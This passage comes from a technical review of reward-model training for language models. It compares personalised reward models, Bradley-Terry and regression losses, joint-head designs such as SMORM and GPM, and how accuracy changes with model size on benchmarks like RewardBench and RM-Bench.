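For few-shot adaptation, they fitted V and w̄ to 140 Community Alignment annotators, then learned only δ_u for 60 new ones.

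| Labelled pairs per new user | Original head (%) | Shared direction only (%) | With fitted deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Personalisation never beat giving a new user the population's reward. With five or ten pairs, it lowered accuracy by more than a point on average, probably because the deviations fitted noise. A developer with these data would do just as well with the shared direction alone, which is an ordinary scalar head.

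A null result could also mean that RBD cannot find individual tastes in data of this kind. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's embeddings. They removed the existing preference along one direction and added an artificial signal that half the users liked and half disliked. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the added signal to 83 per cent with it, and RBD put 99 per cent of users in the correct group.

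However, the added signal was very strong, at half the median length of a real embedding difference. A vector's component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length, so the artificial preference was roughly 32 times larger than the natural variation along such a direction. The control shows that RBD would have found a preference of that size in PRISM, but not how small a preference it could detect.

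### The dispute over LoRe's accuracy

In the same Community Alignment tests, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the original head. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since LoRe reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on its training pairs, compared with 72.5 per cent for RBD. They also turned off LoRe's penalty for moving away from the original head, and describe this as the most favourable setting for LoRe. That is questionable, because a strong enough penalty should have raised LoRe's score to about that of the original head.

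Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the higher accuracies published for LoRe. They attribute the gap to a bug in the released preprocessing code, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the backbone with stray brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation, even on held-out pairs. Correcting the formatting lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98 to about 59 per cent, roughly the level of the original head on PRISM.

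In a separate error, the code used a column from an internal layer of the backbone in place of the original reward head.

The bug may not fully explain LoRe's published results, because the published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0 per cent, far below the 98 per cent that Eldagla and colleagues obtained with the faulty formatting. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public correction or reply from the LoRe team. Until one appears, LoRe's published accuracies are poor evidence that per-user weights help on real data.

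### Similar tastes or hidden differences

RBD's results may mean that people's tastes differ little along these directions. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalisation helped more when users disagreed more. The benefit was largest on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences, where at least one user dissented on every pair. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by five people, most personalised methods performed about the same as an ordinary reward model. The majority's choice already matched each person's 81 to 87 per cent of the time.

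People are also inconsistent, which limits what any model of their tastes can predict. Dong and colleagues suggest that a person's consistency is unlikely to exceed 90 per cent, although they had no repeated labels to measure it with. If they are right, personalisation could have added only a few points for those five people.

The other possible explanation is that tastes do differ but the data or embeddings hide the differences. PRISM has few labels per person, and its participants held their own conversations, so they seldom judged the same responses. Limited data is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where even annotators with at least 250 pairs showed no benefit. But both tests used frozen embeddings from a reward model trained to give everyone the same score, and that training did little to favor embeddings that preserve features some people like and others dislike.

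*Personalized RewardBench* provides some evidence for hidden differences between users. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed a user's stated criteria and one that avoided them. The best reward model, which saw neither the criteria nor the user's history, reached 75.9 per cent accuracy in its best subject area. Gemini-3-Flash reached between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent when given the criteria. The responses therefore contain enough information to tell which one suits the user, if the judge knows what that user wants.

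Inferring a user's preferences from past behaviour was harder. Adding a user's raw history to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used the history to predict the user's criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level.

This benchmark cannot test LoRe or RBD directly, because it has only one question per user, which leaves no data for fitting the user's weights. Its pairs are also more clear-cut than ordinary ones, since Gemini-3-Flash wrote them to differ on the user's criteria. The responses in a pair differ in more than personal fit. Annotators gave the chosen responses average helpfulness ratings of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55, which helps explain how a model with no information about the user can get three quarters of the pairs right.

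The benchmark's criteria are also specific to each question. The same person may want practical steps in an answer about a difficult manager and historical background in an answer about a painting. LoRe and RBD keep each user's weights fixed across prompts, so they can represent this person only if a shared direction already captures both preferences. People's stable individual tastes could be weak even if they want very different things from particular answers.

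*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several personalised reward models, including LoRe, with a ranker that needed no labelled pairs from individual users. The ranker matched the strongest of these models on all three datasets. This suggests that each user's labels did little to improve the personalised models, though it does not show that users' tastes are alike.

On balance, the evidence counts against large, stable differences between users along linear directions in these embeddings. It does not rule out smaller differences, or tastes that depend on the question. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs, with some people judging them twice. They could then measure how much of the disagreement is consistent, and check whether training the backbone on labels from known users makes the disagreement predictable.

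## Comparing and combining the two training losses

Published scores rarely show whether the Bradley-Terry loss or squared error works better, because scalar and attribute models also differ in their prompts, responses, backbones and annotators. A fair comparison needs both preference labels and attribute ratings for the same responses.

### The same responses with ratings and pairwise labels

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the two losses on HelpSteer2, whose annotators gave both ratings and preferences. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. Every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

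The researchers tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The regular version ignores the strength of the preference. The margin version subtracts a number m from the score gap, as Llama 2's loss did, with m running from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The third, Scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the loss by m instead:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The scaled loss is like showing the model a "much better" pair, for which m is 3, three times. If the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3, the gradient is 0.50 under the margin loss but only 0.14 under the scaled loss. If it ranks the pair wrongly by 3 points, the gradients are 1.00 and 2.86. Serious mistakes therefore drive most of the updates under the scaled loss, while the margin loss keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

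| Training | RewardBench | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
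| Helpfulness, then regular | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best model trained with squared error alone beat the best trained with Bradley-Terry alone by 0.3 points. A score near 93 on RewardBench has a standard error of roughly half a point, so this is effectively a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters less than using everything the annotators recorded. The model trained with the regular Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't use the strength of preference, scored 1.2 points below the one trained with the scaled version. However, Xie and colleagues saw no consistent gain from weighting by preference strength in a similar way with backbones of 2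 and 3 billion parameters.

The two datasets are closely but not exactly matched. The squared-error models were trained for two passes over ratings of about 20,000 responses, while the Bradley-Terry models were trained for one pass over pairs containing at most 13,532 responses.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers used RewardBench to choose among their models. For each row of the table, they tried three learning rates, tested several checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the highest score. They also used RewardBench to choose the five attribute weights. All the scores are therefore somewhat inflated, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

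### The recipe that reached 94.1

The combined recipe trains one model in two stages and then adjusts its weights:

1. The backbone and a one-output head learn to predict helpfulness ratings with squared error.
2. Training continues from those weights on the pairwise labels, with the scaled loss.
3. A method called ExPO takes the change in weights between the first two stages and extends it in the same direction.

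The second stage raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. For the third stage, the researchers tried 28 extrapolation factors and chose 1.52, which gave a score of 94.1. On 1 October 2024, this was the highest score among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard.

The second stage helped because the pairwise labels contained information that the ratings did not. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues replaced them with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than after the first stage. This fits their finding that annotators often had a consistent preference between two responses with equal helpfulness ratings.

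The order of the stages also matters. Starting with Bradley-Terry and finishing with squared error gave 92.2, which is worse than squared error alone. The Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, far outside the rating scale. A response with a score of −15 and a rating of 3 has a squared error of 324, so the first updates mostly move scores into the range of the ratings and may undo what the model has learned.

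Cleaning the data had as large an effect as changing the loss. Keeping the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the annotations instead of the three closest lowered it further to 92.3. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's had a smaller effect, leaving the score at 93.3.

### Since October 2024

The same NVIDIA group soon stopped using RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best models already scored above 95 per cent on it and that the benchmark contains cues that reveal the correct answer. In its mathematics pairs, for example, correct answers appear in one format and wrong answers in another.

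On RM-Bench, the model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7 per cent overall and 48.0 per cent on the hard comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on the HelpSteer2 pairwise labels with the scaled loss alone, starting from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It scored 77.3 per cent overall and 64.5 per cent on the hard comparisons. Because the backbones differ, these results can't isolate the effect of the combined recipe, but they give no evidence that its advantage extends beyond RewardBench.

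Their new dataset has 40,476 comparisons, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The scalar models trained on it use only the scaled loss, without a first stage on ratings. With the same loss and backbone, the choice of training data changed RM-Bench scores by nearly nine points, from 73.5 per cent for a model trained only on code to 82.4 per cent for one trained on the multilingual part. A model trained on the three English parts reached 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

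The group's generative reward models still combine ratings and preferences. They write a critique of two responses, then predict a helpfulness score for each and the strength of the preference between them. Reinforcement learning penalises errors in all three numbers. The best results from a single critique were 84.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 75.1 per cent on JudgeBench, but each judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score. These models also started from a different backbone, trained to reason, so the results do not show how much combining the two kinds of label helped.

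### Separating the loss from the number of outputs

A scalar Bradley-Terry model and a five-attribute regression model differ in both training loss and number of outputs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. A model with one output can be trained with squared error, as the helpfulness-only model is, and a model with several outputs can be trained entirely with Bradley-Terry. ODIN, an earlier reward model, does the latter with one output for quality and one for length.

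*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss while keeping a single output. Its model is a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions. Several small language models take turns working on a problem. At each turn, a search procedure tries alternative messages and uses the reward model's scores to decide which to pursue.

Each step's value in the training data was the average final reward of the simulated runs that passed through it, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The squared-error version learned to predict this value, while the Bradley-Terry version learned which of two alternative steps from the same point had the higher value. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each version guided the search.

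| Test | 1.5B, squared error | 1.5B, Bradley-Terry | 7B, squared error | 7B, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.5 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.1 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

Bradley-Terry did better in all eight comparisons, although some of its leads are no larger than the variation between runs. As model size increased, its lead grew from 4.3 to 9.6 points on GSM8K but shrank from 3.2 to 1.2 points on MATH.

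One likely reason for the advantage is that squared error also rewards a model for predicting how hard a problem is. Suppose two possible steps have values of 0.8 and 0.6 on an easy problem, and two others have values of −0.6 and −0.8 on a hard one. Predicting 0.7 for both steps on the easy problem and −0.7 for both on the hard one gives a squared error of only 0.01 per step, but doesn't help choose the better step for either problem. The difficulty of the problem cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model has to learn which step is better.

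The training data may also have favoured Bradley-Terry. Both versions used the same simulated runs, but for Bradley-Terry, Yazdani and colleagues paired the highest-valued steps with the lowest-valued ones, up to eight pairs per problem. The squared-error version trained on complete solutions, without this selection. Together with the near-tie on HelpSteer2, the result suggests that the better loss depends on the labels and on how the scores are used.

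### SMORM, with both losses on one backbone

The recipe behind the 94.1 score applies the losses one after the other. The Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model (SMORM), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies them together, to a Bradley-Terry head and an attribute head on one backbone. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

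loss = average Bradley-Terry loss over pairs + average squared error over rated responses

By default the two terms have equal weight. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. Separate heads also avoid the scale mismatch that hurt the reversed recipe, because the Bradley-Terry scores don't have to fit the rating scale.

A developer can score a response in three ways:

- SMORM-F uses only the Bradley-Terry head.
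- SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute head's outputs.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both heads.

A plain mean of HelpSteer2's attributes rewards verbosity and complexity. Averaging the Bradley-Terry and regression heads gives more influence to whichever has the wider range of scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not tie its head's range to the rating scale.

### What the two theorems establish

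The first theorem concerns the relationship between the heads. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, once both heads have reached their best possible weights, every response satisfies

mean attribute score ≥ c × Bradley-Terry score − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high Bradley-Terry score then guarantees a minimum level of attribute quality, which is their explanation for why SMORM-F can do about as well as SMORM-M.

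The theorem assumes that attributes and overall preference are positively correlated. In the paper's formulas, this means that the sum of the attribute head's predictions must on average be at least as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones. HelpSteer2 makes this plausible, since its other four attributes all correlate positively with helpfulness. The condition can still hold when the attributes favour the rejected response in many pairs, because it concerns only the average.

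The assumption can also fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained an attribute model on HelpSteer2 alone, then subtracted its scores for the rejected responses in RM-Bench from its scores for the chosen ones. On the hard comparisons, the average differences were 0.26 for helpfulness, 0.32 for correctness, −0.28 for coherence, −0.56 for complexity and 0.05 for verbosity. These add up to −0.21, so the summed scores favor the rejected response on average. RM-Bench is designed to set style against correctness, so these pairs are not typical, but a policy trained to raise its reward may produce similar responses.

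With SMORM, the sum on the same comparisons was +1.00, but the verbosity output was higher for the concise responses than for the detailed ones. Unless the published table reverses the sign, this output no longer measured verbosity. Joint training may therefore make the attribute head better at predicting preferences but its individual ratings harder to interpret.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem only sets a minimum for a response's mean attribute score, so it doesn't guarantee that a response with a higher Bradley-Terry score also has a higher mean attribute score. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 must have a mean attribute score of at least 1, and a response with a score of 2 must have at least 0. The first could have a mean of 1 and the second a mean of 3. In addition, ε grows when hidden states vary little in some direction,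 which is common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the guaranteed minimum may be too low to be useful.

The proof also treats the backbone as fixed and finds the best weights for each head separately. The same bound would hold for two heads trained separately on any frozen backbone, so it cannot explain why joint training helps. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss on the grounds that both lead to the same direction, which is not true in general.

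According to the second theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower expected squared error than training each alone, provided there is enough data. Every label provides some information about the best weights for the shared backbone, so adding a second set of labels makes the learned weights depend less on which examples happened to be in the sample.

This argument requires one setting of the backbone to be right for both kinds of label. If the pairwise judges and the raters apply different standards, the backbone has to compromise and both heads may become biased, but the proof assumes that this bias is zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found signs of such a conflict when they varied the weight on the attribute loss from 0.01 to 10. The Bradley-Terry head did slightly worse at 10 than when trained alone, as did the attribute head at 0.01. Both heads improved at the weights in between.

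Positive correlation matters less here than the paper suggests. The proof squares the overlap between an attribute's gradient and the gradient for overall preference, so a strong negative overlap adds as much information as an equally strong positive one. For example, ratings of how many errors a response contains would correlate negatively with preference, but they would still train the backbone to detect errors. The theorem requires that the attributes and the preference depend on some of the same features.

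### SMORM's RewardBench results

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained SMORM on two combinations of data. The smaller combines 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, with HelpSteer2's human ratings. The larger combines 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. The 2B backbone is Gemma and the 7B backbone is Mistral. "Alone" means a separate model trained on only one kind of label, and the joint scores come from SMORM-F and SMORM-L.

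| Backbone and pairs | Bradley-Terry head, alone | Bradley-Terry head, joint | Attribute head, alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 40K | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 2B, 400K | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 7B, 40K | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| 7B, 400K | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Both heads improved in every setting, the attribute head by 4.4 to 13.9 points and the Bradley-Terry head by 3.5 to 9.3. Some of the attribute models started with low scores. The 2B model trained on UltraFeedback started at 50.6, about the same as guessing.

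The joint models also saw more data than either model they were compared with, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of two losses from the benefit of more labels. An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone separates them better. The researchers converted each dataset's ratings into pairs and trained on both forms, which added no new judgements. The attribute head's score rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. These gains suggest that the second loss is useful in itself, but all the models in this experiment were weak. Elsewhere, the paper lists another reward model with a backbone of the same size that scored 90.9.

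The baselines for the Bradley-Terry head came from earlier work on GRM, a reward model that also trains on text generation. In that work, the best version of GRM scored within 0.3 to 1.5 points of SMORM-F in all four settings, without using any attribute ratings. Other kinds of additional training may therefore provide much of SMORM's gain. But when Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran GRM, it did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model, so the comparison depends on whose results are used.

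The paper's abstract also reports that a 7B model outperformed a 70B one. They scored 89.0 and 88.8, and both had trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. The 7B model also trained on 40,000 additional pairs and used a gate to weight its attributes, so the comparison shows that cheap pairwise labels can make up for a smaller backbone on this benchmark.

### Why labels for one head help the other

Each head can use only what the hidden state contains. If the backbone gives the two answers about Schrödinger's cat almost the same hidden state, the attribute head will predict almost the same correctness for both. Suppose the hidden states differ by 0.1 along a direction that tracks factual errors, and the correctness output has a weight of 2 on that direction. The predicted ratings then differ by only 0.2. If training on pairwise labels for other factual errors widens the difference in hidden states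 to 1.5, the same weight gives a difference of 3, so the attribute head improves without any new ratings.

HelpSteer2 filtered out unsafe content, and the 7B attribute model trained on that dataset alone scored 54.3 per cent on RewardBench's safety section. Joint training with 40,000 pairs raised this to 83.6. With the larger combination, the attribute head's safety score rose from 68.6 to 86.4, almost level with the 86.7 of the Bradley-Terry model trained alone. On harder chat, the 7B attribute head gained only 1.7 points with the smaller combination and lost 4.1 with the larger one.

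However, the 7B Bradley-Terry model trained alone on 40,000 pairs scored only 64.9 on safety, while both heads of the joint model scored above 80. Sharing information from the pairs therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The ratings must also have changed the backbone in a way that helped the Bradley-Terry head.

To fit pairwise labels, the hidden state only has to contain enough information to pick the winner. If chosen responses are usually both correct and detailed, the backbone can merge the two qualities into one direction. Training on attribute ratings penalizes this merging, because a short correct answer needs a high correctness rating and a low verbosity rating. The backbone then has to represent the two qualities separately, and it still does if the developer discards the attribute head after training.

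Even with separate directions, removing the bias requires some training pairs in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one. It may take far fewer, though, because the Bradley-Terry head only has to adjust its weights on two existing directions.

It is unclear how many ratings this takes. SMORM's attribute head predicted all of a dataset's attributes, whereas the model that scored 94.1 used only helpfulness. Training a SMORM model with a single helpfulness output would show whether the benefit comes from separating several qualities or from training on a second kind of label.

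## Prediction accuracy at different model sizes

An improvement measured on a 2-billion-parameter reward model may shrink or disappear at 8 or 70 billion parameters, where a plain Bradley-Terry model already makes far fewer mistakes. The General Preference Model (GPM) and a Bradley-Terry model were trained on the same preference pairs at two sizes, so comparing them tests this directly.

### GPM and Bradley-Terry on the same 80,000 pairs

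Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and GPM on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, using both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as backbones. They used two passes through the data and the same learning rate and batch size for every run. On RewardBench, GPM averaged 82.29 with the 2B backbone, compared with 74.85 for the scalar model, and 91.90 with the 8B backbone, compared with 90.56.

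The Bradley-Terry model made fewer errors at 8B than at 2B, which left less room for improvement, so the relative reduction in errors is a fairer measure of GPM's advantage than points gained. At 2B, GPM cut the error rate from 25.15 to 17.71 per cent, a reduction of 30 per cent. At 8B, it cut the rate from 9.44 to 8.10 per cent, a reduction of 14 per cent, or about half as much.

These results are for the best GPM at each size. The table also gives the mean result for 16 GPM versions trained at each size.

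| RewardBench section | 2B, Bradley-Terry | 2B, best GPM | 2B, mean of 16 | 8B, Bradley-Terry | 8B, best GPM | 8B, mean of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.3 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Harder chat | 63.4 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| Safety | 85.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Reasoning | 83.0 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| **Average** | **74.9** | **82.3** | **81.0** | **90.6** | **91.9** | **91.0** |

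At 2B, more than four fifths of the gain came from the two chat sections. They contain only 814 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs but make up half of the average, which weights all four sections equally. Accuracy on the safety section was slightly lower with GPM at both sizes.

The advantage of the general preference model (GPM) shrank with model size in some categories but not all. On ordinary chat, the best GPM made 38 per cent fewer errors than Bradley-Terry at 2B and 44 per cent fewer at 8B, although the 8B gain amounts to only 18 pairs. On harder chat, the reduction fell from 34 per cent at 2B to 12 per cent at 8B. On reasoning, it made a third fewer errors at 2B but 29 per cent more at 8B.

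Of the 7.44-point gain at 2B, 5.48 points came with the first plane, which represents each response with two numbers instead of one. The 2B GPM scored 80.33 with one plane, 80.43 with two, 82.29 with three and 81.00 with four. At 8B, the scores for one to four planes were 91.37, 91.60, 91.86 and 91.90.

### Sixteen versions at each size

The headline scores use the number of planes that did best on RewardBench itself, which was three for the 2B model and four for the 8B model. Averaging over all 16 versions avoids picking the number of planes by its RewardBench score. The versions have one to four planes, with or without the gate that weights the planes, and with or without rescaling each vector to length 1.

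On average, GPM scored 6.2 points higher than Bradley-Terry at 2B parameters, with 25 per cent fewer errors, and 0.5 points higher at 8B, with 5 per cent fewer. Every 2B version of GPM beat Bradley-Terry by more than five points, but three of the 16 versions at 8B scored below it. All 16 scored lower than Bradley-Terry on reasoning at 8B, by 3.2 points on average, and higher on ordinary chat.

The best design also changed with model size. Versions with a gate but no rescaling had the highest average at 2B (81.6) and the lowest at 8B (90.5, just under Bradley-Terry). The standard design, which has both a gate and rescaling, averaged 81.0 at 2B and 91.7 at 8B. A developer who chose it in advance could have expected a gain over Bradley-Terry of about 6 points at 2B and 1 point at 8B.

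### Other differences between the two tests

The 2B and 8B backbones come from different companies, so the comparison changes the model family along with the size. Even within one family, two sizes would be too few to establish a trend. The training details also list a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 backbone, but the results tables don't include it.

The 2B Bradley-Terry model may also be an unusually weak baseline. It scored only 67.3 per cent on ordinary chat, which is normally the easiest section. Zhang, Liu and colleagues list another Bradley-Terry model, with a 2B Gemma backbone and different training pairs, which scored 94.7 per cent on that section but only 37.5 per cent on harder chat.

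Part of GPM's lead could come from tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tuned GPM's constant τ on validation data but describe no such tuning for Bradley-Terry. Their value of 0.1 multiplies every score difference by ten, which changes how quickly the model learns at a given learning rate.

The usual arguments for GPM do not explain its gain at 2B. RewardBench contains no cycles, so GPM's ability to model cyclic preferences gives it no advantage there. The limit on GPM's pair scores is not the reason either, since the versions without rescaling have no such limit and gained just as much.

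At 8B, differences in training can affect accuracy more than GPM's advantage over the Bradley-Terry baseline. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists a score of 93.1 for an earlier Skywork scalar model with the same Llama backbone and the same collection of pairs. That is higher than the baseline and all 16 versions of GPM.

### Forty backbones, each trained both ways

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a wider check, but on attribute models rather than GPM. They trained each of 40 backbones, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, twice on HelpSteer2, once on its pairwise labels with the Bradley-Terry loss and once on its five attribute ratings with squared error. They tuned the learning rate in every case. The table gives RewardBench averages for three of the model families.

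| Backbone | Bradley-Terry | Attribute regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 61.6 | 59.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.6 | 78.6 | +12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | 80.8 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | 86.5 | +10.4 |
| Falcon3 1B | 54.8 | 53.9 | −0.9 |
| Falcon3 3B | 58.8 | 75.2 | +16.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 58.1 | 82.7 | +24.6 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.7 | 85.9 | +28.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 78.0 | +8.1 |
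| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 88.1 | +15.8 |

Attribute regression was more accurate on 37 of the 40 backbones, and its lead did not shrink with size. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 points in the Qwen2.5 family from 1.5B upwards and grew in the other two families. Neither Qwen2.5 7B nor Gemma 2 9B has a clearly smaller gap than the smaller models in its family, although Ahrabian and colleagues give both as examples of the gap being much smaller for stronger models. Qwen2.5 7B does have a small gap for a backbone of its size.

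However, the growing lead reflects failed Bradley-Terry runs more than the strengths of attribute models. The Falcon3 scores for Bradley-Terry barely change between 1B and 10B, and the 10B model scored only 53.1 per cent on ordinary chat, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The Bradley-Terry models may also have been trained too little. One pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs, in batches of 64, gives about 100 weight updates, while two passes over about 20,000 rated responses give more than 600.

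Other results on the same data support this explanation. At 70B, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no difference between the two losses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) turned HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss for at least two passes. The model averages 89.3 across the four RewardBench sections, compared with 76.1 in the table. Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected their score for style by fitting weights for length and formatting to the test labels, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The correction may account for some of the 13-point difference, but probably not all of it.

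The study of 40 backbones therefore gives little reason to think that attribute models gain more from size than scalar models do. But it shows that attribute models are easier to train on a small dataset with a standard recipe, which could matter to a developer who can make only a few training attempts.

### Models of equal size can differ more than models of different sizes

The attribute scores are useful even without the Bradley-Terry column, because they all come from the same dataset and recipe. Accuracy rose with size in all three families, but unevenly. Qwen2.5 gained 19.6 points between 0.5B and 1.5B, 2.2 between 1.5B and 3B, and 5.7 between 3B and 7B.

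Scores vary just as much among backbones of similar size. For the sixteen backbones with between 7.2 and 8.6 billion parameters, the attribute models scored from 72.4 to 86.5 and the Bradley-Terry models from 54.5 to 76.1. The attribute model built on Qwen2.5 1.5B outscored several built on backbones more than four times its size.

A new generation of a company's models can raise scores about as much as a large increase in size. The original Gemma 2B scored 64.6, and Gemma 2 2B, released five months later, scored 78.0. That nearly matches the 78.8 of the original Gemma 7B, which has more than three times as many parameters.

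Further training can have a similar effect without changing the model's size. The attribute model scored 72.9 with the raw Llama-3.1-8B as its backbone and 84.2 with a version that the Tulu 3 project had fine-tuned on demonstrations. Two later stages of Tulu training, on preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers, lowered the score to 81.6 and then 80.2.

These figures give a rough idea of how much model family matters in the GPM experiment. In this study, the original Gemma 2B differs by 18.6 points from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and by 14.2 points from the original Gemma 7B. If GPM's backbones behave similarly, perhaps a quarter of the difference between them is unrelated to size.

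### Attribute models with 70 and 340 billion parameters

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained two much larger attribute models on HelpSteer2, both for two passes with the same loss and batch size.

| RewardBench section | Llama-3-70B | Nemotron-4-340B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.3 | 95.8 |
| Harder chat | 80.3 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| **Average** | **88.8** | **92.0** |

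The 340B model made 29 per cent fewer errors, and its largest gain was on harder chat. Wang, Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that HelpSteer2 will produce better reward models as backbones improve.

Model size may explain little of the difference. Four months later, the same group's attribute model built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 92.4 with the same five ratings, slightly more than the 340B model. The model that scored 88.8 started from a Llama 3 backbone without instruction tuning. The 92.4 score may be slightly inflated because the researchers used RewardBench to select the model.

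In the study of 40 backbones, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 88.1, only 0.7 points below Llama-3-70B, which has about eight times as many parameters.

### How scalar models improve with size

A multi-dimensional model has to beat a scalar model of the same size, so its prospects depend partly on how fast scalar models improve. An early estimate appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic. For models trained on pairs about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

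accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training pairs. With natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters add 1.6 percentage points and ten times as many pairs add 3.5. Doubling the data was worth as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. The formula did not carry over to a dataset of summaries, where performance changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

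Wang, Lin and colleagues studied scale more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes decided which answer counted as preferred. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

- On adversarial tests, which contain deliberately flawed answers, all three models improved steadily with more data.
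- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the 1.5B model improved on none of the six, the 7B model on only a few, and the 72B model on all of them.
- On subjective tests, which record the tastes of people or of GPT-4, more data did not help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

Style partly explains why accuracy on the subjective tests stayed flat as the models grew. Larger models' scores depended less on length and formatting, while crowd workers and GPT-4 still rewarded both. After a correction for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the two tests labelled by people, but not on the one labelled by GPT-4.

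Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B models from the same family on three ordinary preference datasets, without the StackExchange data, which allows a comparison by size. The objective columns show averages over eight tests, and the last two columns show accuracy on choices by Chatbot Arena users. All scores include the correction for style.

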